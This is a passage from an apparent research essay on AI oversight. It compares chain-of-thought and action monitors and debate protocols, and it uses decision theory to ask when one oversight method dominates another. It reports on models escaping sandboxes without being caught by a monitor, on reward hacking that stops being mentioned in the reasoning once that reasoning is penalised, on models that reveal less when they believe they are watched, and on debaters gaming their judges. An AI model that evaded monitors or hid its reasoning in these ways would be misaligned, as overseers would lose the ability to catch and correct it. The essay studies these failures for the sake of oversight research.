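OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where the change comes from by tracking how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Ability without written reasoning increased with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. Control over written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models had produced. This differs from OpenAI's finding in March that control fell with further training.

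The two quantities threaten the dominance argument in different ways. A model that can reason without writing leaves less in the record, so reading the record helps less. A model that can control its writing can adapt the record to its readers or mislead them. OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can catch a model, but concludes from them that the chain of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at working without written reasoning. Developers already train for better prediction, so this decline can happen without anyone intending it.

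Comparisons between monitors show a similar change since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning helped. For GPT-6 Astra, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought. Full-context monitoring also became significantly less effective than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, action-only monitors worked better on Astra than before. These results suggest that reading the reasoning now adds less than it did, but they cover only catch rates, so they don't establish dominance in either direction.

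Reading only the actions is not a safe alternative. In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32 per cent on the same measure. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

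AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, but developers may be able to reverse some of it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward involves no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. But it rewards reasoning only for being informative about the output, and an overseer also needs to know about plans that the output doesn't reveal.

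### Discounting and filtering

The argument holds again if the reader knows how far to discount the reasoning. One way to make that possible is to record a verdict on the actions before anyone reads the reasoning, and another afterwards. In the example with reassuring explanations, the reader withdrew half of the correct flags and nine tenths of the false ones. About 22 per cent of the cases whose flags were withdrawn are unsafe, well above the 9 per cent at which blocking becomes worthwhile. An overseer who knows this should block those cases too, which brings the average loss back down from 5.7 to 2.8.

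How much to discount the explanations depends on how often they persuade the reader to withdraw a correct flag. If the share of false alarms withdrawn stays the same, the explanations help as long as the reader withdraws fewer than 18 per cent of the correct flags. Above that share, the overseer does better to act on every original flag. To find out whether a reader is above or below it, the overseer needs test cases known to be unsafe, with reasoning as persuasive as the real model could produce. Testing only with weaker reasoning may make the reader look more resistant to persuasion than it is.

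If no reader passes such a test, the overseer can filter out what the reader handles badly. The overseer has to choose the filter before reading, because a reader already swayed by the reasoning may also misjudge which parts to leave out. The model's reasoning can't influence a fixed rule that keeps the actions and drops the prose. A language model that writes summaries is less safe, because the reasoning might mislead it and its summaries would then repeat the error.

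This kind of filter is a garbling, so it can never help an ideal reader and may hurt even an imperfect one. In the table of invented risks, dropping the reasoning helps on the persuasive model as much as it hurts on the transparent one. An overseer choosing between those two monitors should therefore filter out the reasoning only if they think the model is more likely to be persuasive than transparent.

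## When the choice of method changes the model

Every dominance verdict so far has assumed that the overseer faces the same model whichever method they choose. If the choice of method affects which kind of model they face, one method can have lower risk than another on every possible model and still lead to a higher average loss.

### A better monitor with a worse result

Suppose a developer improves the action-and-reasoning monitor until it resists most persuasion. Its invented risks on the transparent, persuasive and quiet models are now 10, 28 and 60. The action monitor's are 30, 30 and 60, so the improved monitor dominates it. The developer also penalises the model in training whenever the chosen monitor raises a flag.

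Training with the action monitor leaves an 80 per cent chance of a transparent model and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other two. Training with the improved monitor penalises reasoning that shows faults, and a model can avoid the penalty by disguising its reasoning or by no longer writing it down. Suppose this lowers the chance of a transparent model to 10 per cent and raises the chances of the other two to 30 and 60 per cent. The average losses are then as follows.

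| Monitor used in training | Action monitor in use afterwards | Improved monitor in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Action monitor | 33 | 16.8 |
| Improved monitor | 48 | 45.4 |

A developer who uses the action monitor throughout has an average loss of 33, compared with 45.4 for one who uses the improved monitor throughout. Testing the two monitors side by side would not reveal the problem, because the improved monitor does better in both rows.

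The reason is visible in the algebra. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the possible models when the overseer chooses method A or method B. The difference in average loss is

Σ p_A(m) · R(m, A) − Σ p_B(m) · R(m, B) = Σ p_A(m) · [R(m, A) − R(m, B)] + Σ [p_A(m) − p_B(m)] · R(m, B).

If A dominates B, the first sum on the right is zero or negative. The second sum is zero when the method has no effect on the model, but otherwise it can be large. Here the first sum is −2.6 and the second is 15, so the improved monitor's loss is 12.4 higher.

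This reversal happens only if training makes the model worse, not just harder to read. If a quiet model's actions were no more harmful and no harder to catch than a transparent one's, the action monitor would have a risk of 30 on all three models. Any monitor that dominated it would then have an average loss of at most 30, however training changed the probabilities.

### The sure-thing principle and its hidden premise

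The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known case for this kind of reasoning in 1954. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote his example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and thought that hardly any other principle of decision found "such ready acceptance".

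In Savage's theory, an act is a function from states to outcomes, and a single set of probabilities over the states applies to every act. This assumption fits the businessman's case, since his purchase won't affect the election. Baccelli and Hartmann show that two of Savage's axioms are each equivalent to a dominance condition. One of these is essentially the state-by-state comparison an overseer makes with a table of risks.

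Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) contains a standard example of how dominance reasoning can fail. A country must decide whether to disarm, and the states are war and peace. In peace, disarming saves money. In war, the argument goes, it is better to be conquered than annihilated, so disarming is better in both states. This argument leaves out the effect of disarming on the chance of war. Suppose the loss from war is 100 with arms and 80 without, and the loss in peace is 10 with arms and zero without. If the chance of war is 10 per cent with arms and 50 per cent without, the average loss is 19 for arming and 40 for disarming.

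### Causes and mere correlations

Jeffrey's remedy was to weigh each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) showed that this can conflict with dominance even when the act has no effect on the state. In its example, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the person to take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000.

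Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer change what is in them. James Joyce defended the same answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). On this causal view, dominance reasoning is sound as long as the act doesn't influence the state, even if the act is evidence about the state. Followers of Jeffrey also require the state to be probabilistically independent of the act.

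The dispute rarely matters for an overseer who trains on a monitor's verdicts, because training causes changes in the model, and both sides agree that dominance can then fail. The difference between causation and correlation matters more when an overseer interprets past records. Suppose a developer never trains on verdicts but assigns the improved monitor to models it already distrusts. Its records could show the same average losses as before, 45.4 under the improved monitor and 33 under the action monitor. Yet switching the distrusted models to the action monitor would raise their average loss to 48. Most followers of Jeffrey would also keep the improved monitor here, because a developer who knows its own suspicions learns nothing more about a model by choosing a monitor for it.

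A real disagreement would need something closer to Nozick's predictor, such as a model that formed its habits in training by correctly predicting which monitor it would later face.

### Training on the monitor's verdict

A monitor can change a model most directly through the reward in training. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training against a monitor of the chain of thought can produce reasoning that contains bad behaviour the monitor can't detect. What a model learns this way can carry over to tasks outside the training set.

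Google has since published figures from an accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's results:

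- Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks in fact rose by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that caught exactly the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would then have caught 89 per cent of all hacks at the start and 64 per cent at the end.

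In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because the quoted passage gives no figure for hacking in the comparison run. As the invented example showed, the extra hacking is the effect that could make a better monitor worse overall.

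OpenAI had a similar accident with a less alarming result. In May 2026, its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but kept its policy against grading chains of thought, because it expects that enough of this training pressure would make models harder to monitor.

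The safety research organisation Redwood Research examined that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score, a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

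Redwood Research mostly accepted the conclusion but described an effect that these tests could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of those, and the grader penalised it each time, the penalty would apply to only 15 training attempts in a million. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish, and the monitorability score might not change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence at about 3 per cent.

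The Google and OpenAI results are compatible because the pressure differed so much. Google's penalty targeted hacking directly, while OpenAI's graders saw the reasoning in a small share of attempts and apparently made little use of it. A dominance verdict can also hold despite a small shift. In the invented example, moving one percentage point of probability from the transparent to the quiet model adds 0.5 to the improved monitor's average loss. That loss starts at 16.8 and would exceed the action monitor's 33 only after a shift of more than 32 points.

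Hiding the reasoning from the graders doesn't entirely prevent training from changing it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training on outputs alone can affect the reasoning, and offers a countermeasure for each. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because the model writes its output after its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. An overseer who trains against the action monitor therefore can't assume that the model's reasoning will stay the same. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar risk in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where a model trained against a detector that looks for deception in its internal activations may learn to evade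 the detector.

Training can also change models for the better. The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar designed made monitors of the models' reasoning and probes of their activations better at predicting unsafe behaviour, even in models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reasoning can become easier to monitor as a by-product of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If choosing an oversight method improves the model in this way, the dominance argument understates the method's advantage.

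### Selecting models by the monitor's verdict

A monitor can also change which model the overseer faces without changing any individual model. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidates, discards those that the monitor flags and deploys one of the rest. Of the 100, 80 are transparent, 10 are persuasive and 10 are quiet. The improved monitor flags 76 of the transparent candidates for faults in their reasoning and clears all the other candidates, which leaves 4 transparent, 10 persuasive and 10 quiet.

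With the improved monitor in use after deployment, the average loss over these 24 candidates is (4 · 10 + 10 · 28 + 10 · 60)/24, or about 38.3. Picking a candidate at random and using the action monitor would give an average loss of 33. Even if the four transparent candidates that passed the check caused no loss, the average with the improved monitor would still be about 36.7. So the random choice has the lower average loss even if, as one might expect, transparent candidates that pass have fewer faults than those that fail.

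The effect comes from checking candidate models with a monitor that finds faults more easily in some kinds of model than in others. It doesn't require a formal selection rule, because a team that changes its training settings and restarts training whenever the monitor flags a problem is selecting in the same way, even if the monitor's verdicts aren't part of the reward.

### Models that believe someone is watching

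A model may also behave differently because it believes that a monitor is reading its record. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that models revealed less in their reasoning after learning from training documents that it was monitored. Because the effect depends on the model's belief, a monitor that the model doesn't know about has no such effect, and a false announcement could have the same effect as a true one. An audit that deters misbehaviour also works through the model's belief, but it helps the overseer.

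Models seem to think more about oversight as training proceeds. OpenAI found that, during some stages of capabilities training, o3 and its later models increasingly reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee the task. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

A model that thinks about a monitor may still be unable to deceive it, however. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, even when told it was being monitored. The tests gave instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent across more than 13 models, and most were below 10 per cent. The same models succeeded 38 to 69 per cent of the time when the instruction applied to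 their final output. But Cheng later pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control than these figures suggest is normal, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

The earlier calculations for mixtures assumed that the model behaves the same way under either method, so they also fail when its behaviour depends on what it believes about the monitoring. For the transparent model, choosing between the action monitor and the action-and-reasoning monitor by a fair coin toss gave a risk of 20. Now suppose the model knows about the coin toss and stops writing down its reasoning whenever the chance that it will be read is above 40 per cent. It then acts as a quiet model on every task, including those on which the action monitor runs. The mixture's risk is 60, although the action monitor alone would still have a risk of 30.

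### Possible models as possible responses

The standard repair is to describe the states more fully, so that each one specifies what would happen under every act. The philosopher David Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses in a 1981 article. Jeffrey's example now has four states: war whatever the country does, peace whatever it does, war only if it disarms, and war only if it arms. Disarming no longer dominates, because arming is better if war would come only after disarming.

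When the choice of method can change the model, an overseer considers possible responses to the methods instead of possible models. A response specifies which kind of model the overseer would face under each monitor, and it can come from the training process, the selection process or the model itself. With two monitors and three kinds of model, there are nine possible responses. Each cell in the table below gives the action monitor's risk, followed by the improved monitor's.

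| Model under the action monitor | Transparent under the improved monitor | Persuasive under the improved monitor | Quiet under the improved monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 30, 10 | 30, 28 | 30, 60 |
| Persuasive | 30, 10 | 30, 28 | 30, 60 |
| Quiet | 60, 10 | 60, 28 | 60, 60 |

The choice of monitor doesn't affect which of the nine responses is the true one, so dominance reasoning is valid again. But the improved monitor no longer dominates. It is better for six of the responses, equal for one, and worse for the two in which the model would be quiet only under the improved monitor. If an overseer could rule out those two responses, the improved monitor would dominate again. The percentages in the example don't allow this. A quiet model has a probability of 60 per cent under the improved monitor and only 10 per cent under the action monitor, so the two responses must have a combined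 probability of at least 50 per cent.

The repair has to cover more possible responses as the number of methods grows. Six methods and three kinds of model give 3⁶ = 729. If the overseer can't rule out any of them, one method dominates another only if its highest risk is no higher than the other's lowest and its risk is strictly lower under at least one response. Economists call a comparison of one option's worst outcome with another's best "obvious dominance". Baccelli and Hartmann trace it to a 2017 paper by the economist Shengwu Li and describe it as an extremely minimal condition of rationality.

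No pair of methods in the original table of invented risks meets this condition. Even the unaided reviewer becomes admissible, since its risk might be 40 when every other method would lead to a model on which that method's risk is at least 50. Some of the original dominance verdicts hold again if the overseer can rule out the quiet model under every method. The action monitor's risk is then always 30 and the reviewer's is at least 40, so no response could make the reviewer the better choice. Debate still doesn't dominate the summary monitor, because debate's highest risk is 34 and the summary monitor's lowest is 24.

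An overseer who hasn't established that either method dominates can still compare their average losses. This requires only the probability of each kind of model under each method, which researchers could in principle estimate by training several times from the same starting point with each monitor. Google's comparison of two runs is a small example. Such experiments can't show how a particular run would have turned out under the other monitor, but the average losses don't depend on that.

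### When the simple argument still holds

The original table is enough if the overseer adds a monitor after training, the model's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the monitor is there, and nobody uses the monitor's verdicts to train or select models. The choice between monitors then cannot affect the model.

The separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents at Anthropic. In one that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the reward process had access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The mistake mattered less than it could have because Anthropic's published case for its models' safety did not rely heavily on reading their reasoning. OpenAI discovered its own accident only after building an automated system to look for such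 cases. An overseer who relies on a dominance argument therefore needs evidence, beyond a written policy, that the verdicts stayed out of training.

The separation also has to hold from one model to the next. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model could inherit reasoning that an earlier one had learned to disguise. Published descriptions of a monitor could also end up in later models' training data.

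A developer can often avoid the problem by choosing the monitor for training separately from the monitor for deployment. In the invented example, the lowest average loss, 16.8, comes from training with the action monitor and using the improved monitor only afterwards. After training, the improved monitor dominates in the ordinary sense, as long as the model doesn't react to it. However, the developer gives up any benefit the improved monitor's verdicts might have had in training, and has to keep them out of the next model's training too.

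## Debate compared with a single adviser and an unaided judge

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, supports a dominance claim for debate that does not depend on invented risks. With perfect play, a judge who hears a debate can settle every question a judge with a single adviser can, and a judge with a single adviser can settle every question an unaided judge can. The columns in this comparison are questions rather than kinds of model, and a loss is a wrong answer from the judge.

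### What each method can settle with perfect play

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, derived the claim by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The AI systems that argue before it have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake. What the judge can settle then depends on whom it hears:

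- An unaided judge settles the class P, which contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- A judge with one adviser settles NP, which contains the questions where every true "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- A judge who hears a debate with polynomially many turns settles PSPACE, which contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

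Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, given any statements the judge has heard. A single adviser has to find a statement x for which H(q, x) is "yes". In a two-turn debate, Alice has to find an x for which H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every reply y that Bob could give. Each further turn adds another quantifier, "there is" for Alice's turns and "for every" for Bob's.

Each class contains the one before it, since a judge can always ignore what a debater says. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The theory therefore shows that debate is never worse than the other two methods, but not that it is ever better.

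A debate can narrow a long argument to one step that the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 16. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the count for 13 to 16. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and finds that it is not prime, so Bob wins.

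Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but if the total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies. For real judges, their case for debate depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a first test, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

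When both debaters play perfectly, the judge also has little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge needs. Suppose the question is what a circuit with s logic gates will output. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her list or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

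With the same method, a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. No method can do much better, because the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question. This gives an overseer who pays for every page read a second reason to prefer debate, provided that Bob can find the wrong gate.

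### Flaws that neither side can locate

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick standard test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but neither has a fast way to find the factors. Alice divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he picks an interval blindly. Alice divides that interval again, and they repeat this until one number remains. Bob wins only if that number is a factor of x.

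Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it arose in experiments. In the example, debate no longer dominates even the unaided judge, because a judge who ran the quick test alone would reject Alice's claim, while one who followed the rules of the debate would almost always accept it. The second judge could ignore the debate and run the test, but many questions have no such test.

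*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, in which the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The side with the right answer can then expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time. But the full argument may be enormous, and the debaters lose the advantage of working out only the disputed part.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's task instead. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was in the direction she named.

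Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that one part is false and gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw from Bob, because she can't find it either.

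However, Bob can also cast doubt on the parts of a true claim. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε chance of changing.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. An error rate of 1/4 in the supporting studies can therefore change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ = 4. If a claim instead requires each of 100 steps to hold, an error rate of 1 per cent per step can be enough, because exactly one of the steps might be wrong every time. In that case, ρ = 100.

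An honest Bob can win on average against false claims even if Alice's argument is unstable. Instability therefore leads the judge to reject some true claims, not to accept false ones. The judge accepts fewer false claims than in the original form of debate but rejects more true ones, so neither form dominates the other. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a faulty definition of stability in an earlier preprint.

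### Random checks in place of finding the flaw

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol for the same class of problems without either limitation. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the parts, and she loses at once if the result exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that part until a human can judge what remains.

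Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a question support her, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support are then wrongly counted, so a random draw from those papers exposes her at least one time in four. If she instead claims 50 papers out of 99, one wrongly counted paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice loses if she relies on the second argument.

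After d rounds of splitting, a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so 293 independent debates catch the claim with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If every claim had 99 parts, checking them all would take 99³ human judgements, or about 970,000. The saving disappears when every step of a long chain has to hold. Halving a chain of 1,024 steps ten times gives ρ = 2 and d = 10, so the guaranteed probability falls to 1 in 1,024, which is one divided by the number of steps.

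Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for any method that can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. To be right with 99 per cent probability, such a method needs at least 0.98 · ρᵈ judgements, or 63 in the example. No such method can therefore reduce the number of judgements their protocol needs by more than a modest factor.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters: each does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Dominance here compares a debater's strategies rather than an overseer's methods, though it still helps the overseer because Bob no longer has to adapt his strategy to Alice's. But the proof assumes that the human's final judgement is always correct and that an honest Alice can answer every part of her own argument.

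### The 2024 experiments

Fallible judges may do much worse than the theorems suggest. Kenton and colleagues tested this with language models in every role. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued over three rounds, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. In the reading tasks, the arguing models could see an article that the judge could not. In the closed tasks, which included mathematics and logic, all the models had the same information. One further task used images.

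On all three types of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser whose side the experimenters assigned at random. The comparison with an unaided judge gave mixed results.

| Type of task | Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Reading | GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better |
| Closed | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Closed | GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
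| Closed | Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Closed | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| Images | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

If each type of task is a column, debate dominates the randomly assigned adviser in these tests. Neither debate nor the unaided judge dominates the other. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge, for example, debate was better on the reading tasks and worse on the closed ones.

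Debate's result against the single adviser depends on the adviser's side being assigned at random. When the AI chose its own side, it chose correctly on 88 per cent of the reading questions, 84 per cent of the closed questions and 71 per cent of the image questions. Judges were then more accurate on the reading tasks with a single adviser than with debate.

Suppose, for illustration, that judges with a single adviser are right 95 per cent of the time when the AI has chosen the right answer and 20 per cent of the time when it has chosen the wrong one. With debate, they are right 90 and 50 per cent of the time. If the AI chooses correctly half the time, judges are right 70 per cent of the time with debate and 57.5 per cent with a single adviser. If it chooses correctly 88 per cent of the time, they are right 85.2 per cent of the time with debate and 86.0 per cent with a single adviser. The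 two methods are equally accurate when the AI is right about 86 per cent of the time, so the choice between them depends on how often the overseer expects the AI to be wrong.

Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting the debate to a single round, although in theory debate gains its extra power from additional rounds. But the debaters had not been trained to debate, and the researchers stress that results might differ with models trained on the judge's verdicts.

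### Human judges and trained debaters

Later experiments filled both gaps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, so their accuracy beforehand serves as the unaided baseline. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser. Both methods improved accuracy among the sceptics, and debate's lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant.

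In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and AI models judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people, but a single adviser did not improve their accuracy (51.25 per cent before and 48.75 after). With AI judges, debate did no better than a single adviser, and its effect varied between models. In one condition, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26 to 78.95, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Experiments that use weak AI judges in place of people may therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

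*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In that study, a weak judge scored a stronger model's answers with or without a critic. The critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, not from the arguments that followed.

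*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a training method, with an AI judge supplying the reward. It compared three formats: Alice argued alone (one turn), Bob replied to her (two turns), or Alice also answered Bob's reply (three turns). When she argued alone, Alice learned to game the judge, for instance through impersonation or by writing that the judge was convinced. With a deliberately weakened judge, the verdicts stayed most reliable and the trained model was most accurate with three turns, and both results were worst with one. Training with the weakened judge and three turns produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and two turns.

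Additional turns may therefore help in training even if they make no difference to untrained debaters. A comparison of judges' accuracy before training would not have shown this benefit.

### When accuracy is the wrong loss

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to make AI systems truthful. A judge who believes whatever the AI argues for can be accurate without exercising any oversight. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so such a judge would have been right equally often.

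They propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

log p_T − log p_F,

where p_T is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

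Changing the loss in this way can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose the AI argues for the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The trusting judge then gives the right answer an average probability of 0.9, but has an agent score difference of log 1 − log 1 = 0. An unaided judge who always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 has a lower average, but has an agent score difference of log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39, so only the unaided judge gives the AI a reason to be truthful.

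Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a squared-error version, which simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F) and so has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, compared with 1.24 for the unaided judge and between 0.28 and 0.37 for a single adviser.

The adviser's low score means the judge believed it almost as readily when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. By this measure, questioning an adviser was much worse than having no help. For a test of this size, the adviser's deficit is substantial, but debate's lead over the unaided judge is small. An overseer who only wants to use an AI's current answers may still prefer to measure accuracy, while one who trains the AI on the verdicts needs to know which behavior those verdicts reward.

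### Wider gaps in ability

An overseer may not know how much more capable the overseen system is, so each possible gap in ability can serve as a possible model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated success rates across such gaps for four games between an overseer and an opponent. They gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

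p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a probability of 1/2, and a disadvantage of 400 points gives 1/11.

To predict results for stronger systems, the researchers related each rating to the player's general ability. In their model, the rating in a game stays flat until the player has enough ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the player has mastered the game. In debate, where the judge is the overseer, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed roughly constant. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, the attackers' ratings rose much faster than the overseers'.

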